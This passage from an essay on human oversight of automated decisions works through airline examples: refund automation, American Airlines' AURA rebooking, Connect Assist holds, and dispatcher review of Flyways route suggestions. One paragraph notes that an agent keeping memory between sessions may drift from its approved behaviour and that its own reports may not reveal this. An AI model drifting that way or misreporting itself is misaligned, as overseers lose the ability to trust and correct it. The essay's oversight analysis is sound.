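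A more serious objection is that past reliability may predict little once the model changes. Littlewood and Strigini were unwilling to assume that a program was as reliable after a single bug fix as before it, and replacing a language model changes far more than a bug fix does. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, and the airline needs four months to collect 3,000 cases of children travelling alone, no version will be in use long enough to show that it can handle those cases without approval. A person should keep approving them, or the airline should find a control that doesn't depend on the model.

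The objection is weaker for common cases. The airline has already done the expensive part, finding the right answers for 3,000 refunds, so it can run those refunds through the new model overnight. This works only if staff don't keep adjusting the software until it passes those particular cases. Using a fresh batch each month guards against that and keeps the test up to date with new fares and rules.

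### When to tighten the threshold

IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events will trigger a review, such as model updates, changes to tools, new business conditions, worse performance and new legal requirements. It suggests a full review for a model update and a lighter one for small changes to the agent's instructions.

The size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effects, though. One added line telling the agent to "be generous to loyal customers" could alter thousands of refunds. The airline can run its stored cases through the software before and after any change and count how many decisions differ. A clerk can check them all if only four differ, but if 300 differ, people should go back to approving the software's decisions.

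The software needs a separate track record for each new type of case. When the airline introduces a new fare or a country changes its compensation rules, the software should at first send every affected case to a clerk, even if it has handled a million other cases well.

A rise in reversals is harder to interpret. If staff reversed 5 decisions in 1,000 last month and 12 in 1,000 this month, the software may have got worse, or the airline may have added a button that makes it easier to dispute a refusal. An extra audit can show which happened within days. The airline should tighten the threshold while it waits, because a few days of unnecessary review does less harm than leaving errors undetected for that time.

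An agent's behaviour can also change without an update. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent that keeps information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when the organisation approved it, and that monitoring for this should not rely on the agent's own reports. The monthly audit would catch a large change in behaviour, though possibly weeks late.

Tightening the threshold requires enough people to review the extra decisions. If every refund needed approval again after a model update, the airline's two clerks couldn't keep up. The airline could instead keep using the old model while it tests the new one in shadow mode, and switch only once the new one passes. It should therefore ask the vendor, before signing the contract, how long old versions stay available after a new release.

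## Worked example: rebooking passengers and rerouting aircraft in one storm

In this example, thunderstorms near Chicago delay an airline's flights into the city, so some passengers will miss their connections. The storms also lie across the routes of flights that haven't left yet. Software can propose a new itinerary for each passenger and a new route for each aircraft. American Airlines lets its software change itineraries without asking the passenger, but no US airline may let software dispatch an aircraft on its own, because federal rules require two people to approve the flight first.

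### Two ways to save a connection

American began introducing AURA, short for Automated ReAccommodation, in 2023. Elliott's *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?* (2026) explains that it predicts which passengers will miss a connection and rebooks them before they do. According to an internal memo quoted in View from the Wing's *Why You Could Lose Your Seat The Next Time You Connect*, AURA gives their old seats, which the memo calls "discovered inventory," to other passengers who may need the space.

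AURA therefore takes two actions that need separate grades on the six questions used earlier to sort decisions. Reserving a seat on a later flight does the passenger almost no harm, since she can give it up if she makes her connection. Releasing her original seat can delay her by hours, and nobody can easily reverse it once another passenger is sitting there. Same-day rebooking belonged under "act and notify" only if the airline kept other seats open for her, and AURA doesn't keep any open.

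The passengers AURA moves can't all be "certain to misconnect", as the memo describes them, because a late aircraft sometimes makes up time in the air and the connecting flight may be late too. American seems to have expected some mistakes, since the memo also asked staff to report any automated rebooking that looked irregular. Those reports are useful, but they will miss any passenger who stopped hurrying to the gate after reading that her seat was gone.

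American's other tool, Connect Assist, finds departing flights that connecting passengers might miss and proposes a short hold. American Airlines' *Technology is making travel even easier this summer* (2025) describes tests at Dallas-Fort Worth and Charlotte. Before then, staff had looked out for passengers with tight connections and decided case by case whether to wait. By October 2025, staff at six hubs were using the tool to check that a hold wouldn't disrupt the rest of the schedule, according to American Airlines' *Travel reinvented* (2025). Afar's *American Airlines Has Started Holding Some Tight Flight Connections for Customers* adds that the average hold is ten minutes and that passengers get a text telling them how long the aircraft will wait.

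On the ten-level scale, AURA is at about level 7, because it acts and then informs the passenger. Connect Assist is nearer level 4, because it recommends a hold to staff. This difference is partly sensible, because someone who can see the whole schedule should decide whether to hold an aircraft. A ten-minute hold with 150 people aboard delays them by a combined 25 hours. If it saves six passengers a five-hour wait each, it saves 30 hours, but the net gain disappears if the hold makes two of the 150 miss their own connections.

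An airline with both tools should consider holding the aircraft before it releases anyone's seat, because a hold doesn't help a passenger whose seat has already been given to someone else.

### What the airline claims and what passengers report

Elliott reports that American says its rebooking technology has cut the average delay to a customer's final destination by 25% since 2023. In an earlier report on its 2023 performance, American Airlines (2024) credited an unnamed new rebooking tool with a 21% reduction in "delay-to-destination hours". It also reported that 19% more customers flew the option the tool chose for them.

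Early rebooking could well produce savings of this size, but American did not publish how it calculated either figure, and no one independent seems to have checked them. The 19% is also weak evidence that passengers liked the choice, because people who have lost their original seats will often fly the new itinerary for lack of a better one.

In August 2026, Marc Thiessen, a Washington Post columnist, and Beverly Hallberg, a media consultant, complained publicly after each found on the same day that American had taken them off a connecting flight in Chicago. Accounts of what happened next conflict. it-daily's *American Airlines Rebooks Passengers via AI System Without Asking Them* reports that both reached the gate on time and that the airline turned them away. Elliott writes that nobody was turned away at a gate, that Thiessen kept flying, and that Hallberg got her seat back with a phone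 call.

Thiessen's post, quoted in Complex's *Racing to Your Gate?*, fits Elliott's account slightly better. He wrote it while landing, with an hour to spare, so he can't have been describing a refusal at the gate. But the post doesn't show what happened afterwards, and American compensation rules depend on that.

Gatemand (2026), in *Airline's AI rebooks passengers without asking*, claims that no human checks AURA's work. According to its footer, an AI bot wrote the story, so it isn't evidence about how American supervises the tool.

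Other complaints describe worse outcomes. View from the Wing's *American Airlines AI Gave Away Their Seats* discusses passengers who missed a wedding in May 2026 after a gate agent in Miami told them their flight to Boston had closed, although others were still boarding. The blog infers that they had come off a late flight and that AURA had given away their seats. This is plausible but unconfirmed.

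An earlier error seems to have come from a false input rather than a bad prediction. According to View from the Wing's *American Airlines Gives Away Your Seat If They Think You’ll Be Late*, a passenger in Traverse City, Michigan, received an email rebooking him "due to a delay" when his flight was on time. He reached his connecting gate in Chicago, but American had given his seat away, and his trip took seven hours longer. A simple rule could have prevented this by blocking rebookings for a delay when the airline's own flight status shows none.

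These cases show that wrong rebookings happen, but not how often. American carries more than 200 million customers a year, so a handful of complaints could mean either that errors are very rare or that they are moderately common and few people report them.

### When early rebooking pays

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a passenger's flight into Chicago is late. If the airline rebooks her now, she gets one of the last seats on the next flight. If it waits until she has missed her connection, that seat will be gone and she'll arrive three hours later. But if she would have made the connection after all, rebooking her costs her four hours. Let m be the chance that she misses it. Early rebooking saves time on average when

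3 × m > 4 × (1 − m)

which means that m must be above 4/7, or about 57%.

The threshold depends on how much time rebooking could lose or save the passenger. Suppose the next flight leaves in the morning, so rebooking her would delay her 14 hours if she would have made her connection, but still save her three if she would have missed it. The airline should then rebook her only if she is more than 82% likely to miss it.

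Suppose the airline rebooks 10,000 passengers during the storm, and 98% of them would have missed their flights. Those 9,800 people save 29,400 hours in total. The other 200 lose 800 hours, so the net saving is 28,600 hours. The airline can truthfully report a large fall in average delay, but those 200 people lost seats on flights they would have caught, and they get none of the saved hours.

The overall accuracy also doesn't show where the mistakes are. Suppose 9,700 of the passengers each had a 99% chance of missing their flights, and the other 300 had a 65% chance. Rebooking them all would be a mistake for about 97 people in the first group and 105 in the second, so more than half of the wrong rebookings would come from 3% of the cases. Rebooking those 300 people saves only 165 hours on balance, so the airline could treat them differently with very little effect on its average.

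The referral formula gives a similar answer. Suppose an hour of a passenger's time is worth $50, so a wrong rebooking costs her $200, and a clerk's review catches 60% of errors and costs $5, including the delay. At a 2% error rate, a review prevents an average loss of $2.40, so it isn't worthwhile. At the 35% error rate among the doubtful cases, it prevents $42. In a storm, though, the clerks already have a queue they can't clear, and they have no special knowledge of whether a passenger will reach the gate.

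#### Releasing the seat

The 57% threshold is based on treating rebooking as a single action, but the airline could reserve the new seat and release the old one separately. The passenger's three-hour benefit comes from having a seat on the later flight, while her four-hour loss comes entirely from the release of her old seat. The airline could therefore reserve the later seat even if her chance of missing the connection were 30%, as long as it gave that seat back promptly when she boarded the earlier flight.

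The benefit of an early release goes to somebody else. If the airline waits until boarding ends, it can still give the seat to a standby passenger at the gate, but it can't give it to someone who is half an hour away in another terminal. Suppose early release fills nine of ten such seats and late release fills seven, and that each filled seat saves its new occupant three hours. Releasing early then gains 0.2 × 3, or 0.6 hours, for each passenger who really does miss the flight. It pays when

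0.6 × m > 4 × (1 − m)

so m must be above about 87%.

The calculation doesn't count the hours a second passenger gains by taking the seat of a passenger who was on her way. Counting them would lower the threshold, but the airline would then be treating one customer's confirmed seat as something it can use to help another.

On these figures, the software should give up the 9,700 seats whose passengers will almost certainly miss the flight, and hold the 300 whose passengers might still make it until boarding ends. Holding those 300 seats saves their passengers 420 hours, while other passengers lose about 117. If the airline held all 10,000 seats, it would save 800 hours for the passengers who made their flights, but others would lose about 5,900 hours because seats flew empty.

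A real airline would have to measure these quantities. It could count how many passengers turn up for seats it has kept. It could also release seats early on some randomly chosen flights and late on others, then compare how many seats fly empty.

### Asking first, keeping both seats or reversing at the gate

The obvious remedy is to text the passenger and ask. American Airlines already has some of what it would need to do this. Its *Turning disruptions into decisions* (2026) describes an app that shows disrupted passengers their options and lets some of them choose a new flight. The app marks disruptions in green when passengers can rebook themselves and in blue when the airline is already rebooking them, according to The Points Guy's *American Airlines beefs up its mobile app with new features*.

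Asking passengers doesn't work when they can't reply. One of Elliott's readers pointed out that he might be at 35,000 feet, and the alternative could disappear while the airline waited for his answer. Passengers may also be poor judges of their chances. Suppose the airline asked all 10,000 people first, and 60% replied. If everyone who would have made their original flight answered correctly, asking would spare 120 people a wrong rebooking and save a total of 480 hours. But if one in ten of the others also insisted on keeping their original flight, 588 people would miss it and lose a total of 1,764 hours.

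The airline can avoid most of this by reserving the later seat before it asks. Then a passenger who wrongly thinks she'll make the connection still has a seat that evening. The airline should ask whether she wants to give up her old seat, and treat silence as a no while she still has a real chance of making the connection.

Another of Elliott's readers proposed the simplest version of this, which is to reserve the passenger a seat on the later flight and hold her original seat until boarding closes. She doesn't have to read a text or predict anything. The hold resembles the undo periods discussed earlier, except that it ends when boarding closes instead of after a fixed number of minutes. American stops boarding 15 minutes before departure, so a seat on a 6:15 flight would go to standby passengers at 6:00. If the flight is delayed to 6:45, the software has to move the deadline to 6:30.

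The drawback is that each passenger holds two seats on an evening when seats are scarce. This seems acceptable for the 300 doubtful cases, but an airline that did it for everyone would fill its later flights with duplicate reservations while stranded passengers queued for hotel rooms.

Neither method helps the 97 passengers whom the software was almost sure about. If they reach the gate, staff there are the last people who can correct the mistake, and under the usual rule they should be allowed to reverse anything the software can do alone. American's staff may not always be able to, because Complex reports that airport employees have limited power to undo some automated changes. A passenger at the gate may therefore have to phone someone else. According to View from the Wing's *Run to Your Gate, Lose Your Seat*, passengers must request a change to another flight online at least 45 minutes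 in advance, so a passenger who lands 40 minutes before departure has already missed the deadline.

An unverified comment under View from the Wing's article on AURA's introduction shows how arbitrary the result can be. A group ran to a delayed flight to Aruba, found that it hadn't boarded, and got the last four seats. A couple just behind them found that their seats had gone to standby passengers. The agents said they had no control over the automatic system.

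When another passenger already has the seat, staff can offer money to anyone willing to travel later. Schlappig (2026) reports in *American Airlines Commits To Ending Involuntary Denied Boardings* that American has told staff to stop bumping people against their will, and has let them raise their offers and guarantee volunteers a new booking. Staff could use the same authority to correct AURA's mistakes. If all 97 passengers reached their gates and each volunteer cost $500, the airline would pay $48,500, or $5 for each of the 9,700 early releases, which is about the cost of a clerk's review. The offers would correct nearly all of the errors that reach the gate, while the clerk would have caught 60%.

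However, American's promise may not currently protect these passengers. It applies to people the airline counts as denied boarding, and the airline may not count passengers whose reservations the software has already cancelled.

### What the law gives a displaced passenger

US law doesn't require anyone to approve a rebooking beforehand. It requires airlines to pay some passengers afterwards, under 14 CFR Part 250, which covers people with confirmed reservations whom an airline keeps off an oversold flight. For domestic journeys, the airline owes nothing if it gets the passenger to her destination within an hour of the original time. If she arrives one to two hours late, it owes 200% of the one-way fare, up to $1,075. Beyond that, it owes 400%, up to $2,150. A passenger whose one-way fare was $250 and who arrived four hours late would get $1,000.

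It is less clear whether she qualifies after a wrong prediction. View from the Wing argues that the Miami passengers did, because they had checked in, held boarding passes and reached the gate in time. The airline could best reply that they no longer had confirmed reservations, since it had cancelled them. The blog disputes this because none of the regulation's exceptions mentions a mistaken forecast. This is a good argument, since an airline could otherwise avoid the regulation by cancelling a reservation a few minutes before the passenger arrives. But it is one travel writer's reading, and it wouldn't help Thiessen or Hallberg if Elliott is right that neither was refused at the gate.

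A claim can also fail under an exception, such as the one for airlines that substitute a smaller aircraft for operational or safety reasons. The Post Newspaper's *American Airlines promised me a $650 refund for bumping me* (2026) describes how American kept Nicholle Acciarri off a flight from New York to Cleveland. She says a gate agent promised her $650. The airline later called the problem an "equipment downgrade" and gave her a $250 credit, which it raised to $442 after the newspaper's columnist intervened. Storms often force airlines to swap aircraft, so this exception could apply to many passengers on the days when software rebooks the most people.

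A separate US law from 2024 entitles a passenger to a refund if a change makes her arrive at least three hours late on a domestic journey, or six on an international one, and she decides not to travel. This suits someone still at home, but a passenger stranded in Chicago would get back the price of the part she hasn't flown and then have to buy a seat to Cleveland at that evening's fare.

The European Union gives passengers more say. Under its 2004 regulation, an airline that denies a passenger boarding must compensate her and let her choose a refund, the earliest available alternative or a later journey on a date that suits her. Software that picks one new flight and makes it final takes away that choice. The rules can apply in Chicago because they cover the whole of a journey that starts in the EU on a single booking.

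In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a prediction like AURA's. Iberia had cancelled two passengers' boarding passes for a flight from Madrid to Santo Domingo because it expected their first flight to arrive too late. They reached the gate in time, but Iberia had given their seats to others. The Court held that this was denied boarding. Iberia was responsible for the delay in that case, so an airline might argue that the ruling doesn't apply to delays caused by a storm.

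In 2023 the Court added that an airline that tells a passenger in advance it will refuse to board her owes compensation even if she never goes to the gate. Under the American rule, by contrast, a passenger who believes a text message saying this and doesn't go to the gate has probably given up her claim, because she wasn't there for the airline to refuse.

When the airline sets its threshold, it should count the 800 hours that passengers lose to the 200 wrong rebookings, even if Part 250 covers none of those rebookings.

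### Who approves an aircraft's route

While the software rebooks passengers, the airline's dispatchers decide how to route its aircraft around the storm. A dispatcher is a licensed specialist on the ground who plans flights and follows them until they land. Under 14 CFR 121.663, the airline must prepare a dispatch release for each scheduled flight. The captain and the dispatcher may sign it only if both believe "that the flight can be made with safety".

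The dispatcher checks the weather, the condition of the aircraft and the airports it might use, and calculates the fuel it needs. The release lists the destination, any alternate airports and the minimum fuel. The captain then reviews the plan and can ask for more fuel or another route, or refuse to go. Neither the captain nor the dispatcher can overrule the other's refusal. A dispatcher may let someone else sign the release for a particular flight, but she can't delegate the decision to dispatch it.

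The captain and dispatcher still share responsibility for the flight after take-off. The dispatcher monitors it and passes on information that affects its safety. If either of them thinks the flight can't continue safely as planned, they must change the plan, and whoever amends the release must record the amendment. Air traffic controllers must also clear the new route. In an emergency that leaves no time for these steps, the captain may do whatever safety requires.

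This is management by consent with two people who have different information. The dispatcher can see storms across several states and which airports are filling up, and the captain knows what the aircraft's radar shows and how the last hour has felt. Each has a fair chance of noticing something the other can't. The students had no such advantage in the experiment where working with a partner didn't reduce errors, because they sat at the same screen with the same information. The dispatcher and captain lose some of that advantage if both rely on one forecast that turns out to be wrong.

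### Software that suggests routes

Alaska Airlines began trying Flyways, software from Airspace Intelligence, in 2020 and adopted it the following year. Flyways combines wind and storm forecasts with expected traffic and closed airspace to predict conditions along each route hours ahead. When it finds a better route, it shows the dispatcher the proposed change and what it would save, and the dispatcher accepts or rejects the change. Humans still sign the release, so an airline can use the software without a change to the rule.

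Dispatchers reportedly accepted about a third of the suggestions in the first six-month trial, and Alaska Airlines estimated that the trial saved 480,000 gallons of fuel. Both figures are several years old.

A third is a low approval rate compared with the 93% of requests that Claude Code's users approved in Anthropic's first account. It suggests that the dispatchers were willing to reject suggestions, but it doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones. They may have known that controllers would refuse a route, seen that it would be rough for passengers, or been too busy to look at it. To find out, the airline would have to record the reason for each rejection and later compare a sample of the rejected routes with the actual weather and traffic.

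Alaska would gain little from pushing the acceptance rate towards 100%. If managers praised dispatchers for accepting suggestions, the dispatchers could accept them without reading them, and the airline would lose the check that the law depends on.

Honest review is also easier because rejecting a suggestion does little harm. The flight already has a plan that two people have approved, and that plan stands if nobody answers the software. Ignoring a good suggestion usually wastes, at worst, a few minutes and some fuel. With AURA, by contrast, a passenger who doesn't respond loses the seat she had.

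The weak point is the dispatcher's limited time during a storm. Suppose the software makes 30 suggestions in an hour, each takes two minutes to assess, and she accepts ten. She would spend the whole hour on them and have no time to watch the flights already in the air. The software should hold back suggestions that save very little when she is busy. It also shouldn't rank routes by savings alone. A shorter path past the edge of a storm may look best at first, but if the storm grows, the aircraft will need a long detour and may reach its destination with less fuel than either signatory expected.

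### Why the thresholds differ

Severity explains much of why rerouting aircraft needs human sign-off and rebooking passengers doesn't. The worst credible result of a bad route is the loss of an aircraft, and no practical number of successful flights could show that software chooses bad routes rarely enough. With 10,000 rebookings in a single storm, the airline can measure its errors within days and compensate passengers for most of them.

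The cost of approval differs almost as much. If a dispatcher on $60 an hour spends ten minutes on a flight with 150 passengers, her review costs about seven cents per passenger. A clerk's review of one person's rebooking costs $5. The dispatcher's review is also more useful, because she can see conditions the route software may have missed, while the clerk mostly sees the same arrival estimate the rebooking software used.

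But the passenger's case doesn't end with the software deciding everything. It ends with different thresholds for actions that AURA combines.

| Action during the storm | Who decides | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a seat on a later flight | The software, which tells the passenger | She loses nothing if she makes her connection |
| Release her old seat when she almost certainly can't arrive | The software, which tells her | Waiting would leave many more seats empty |
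| Release her old seat when she might arrive | The passenger, or nobody until boarding ends | She would bear the cost of a wrong guess |
| Put a wrongly displaced passenger back | Gate staff, without asking a supervisor | They can see that the prediction was wrong |
| Hold a connecting flight | Operations staff, on the software's advice | The delay affects everyone aboard |
| Send an aircraft by a new route | The dispatcher and the captain, on the software's advice | An error could be catastrophic, and the law requires it |

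The second row needs a strict definition, or the software will gradually move doubtful cases into it. "Almost certainly can't arrive" could mean that her aircraft is still on the ground in another city and the flight takes longer than the time left before boarding ends. An 87% prediction wouldn't be enough if nobody had checked the model's calibration in storms.

The two decisions also affect each other. Suppose a passenger's flight from Denver is due at its gate in Chicago at 5:56, her connection stops boarding at 6:00, and she needs ten minutes to walk between the gates. The rebooking software predicts that she will probably miss the connection and is about to release her seat. At the same moment, a dispatcher is considering a route that would bring the Denver flight in 12 minutes sooner. If the dispatcher and the captain choose that route, the passenger will have six minutes to spare.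 The rebooking software should therefore wait for the dispatcher's decision and rerun its prediction whenever a route changes.
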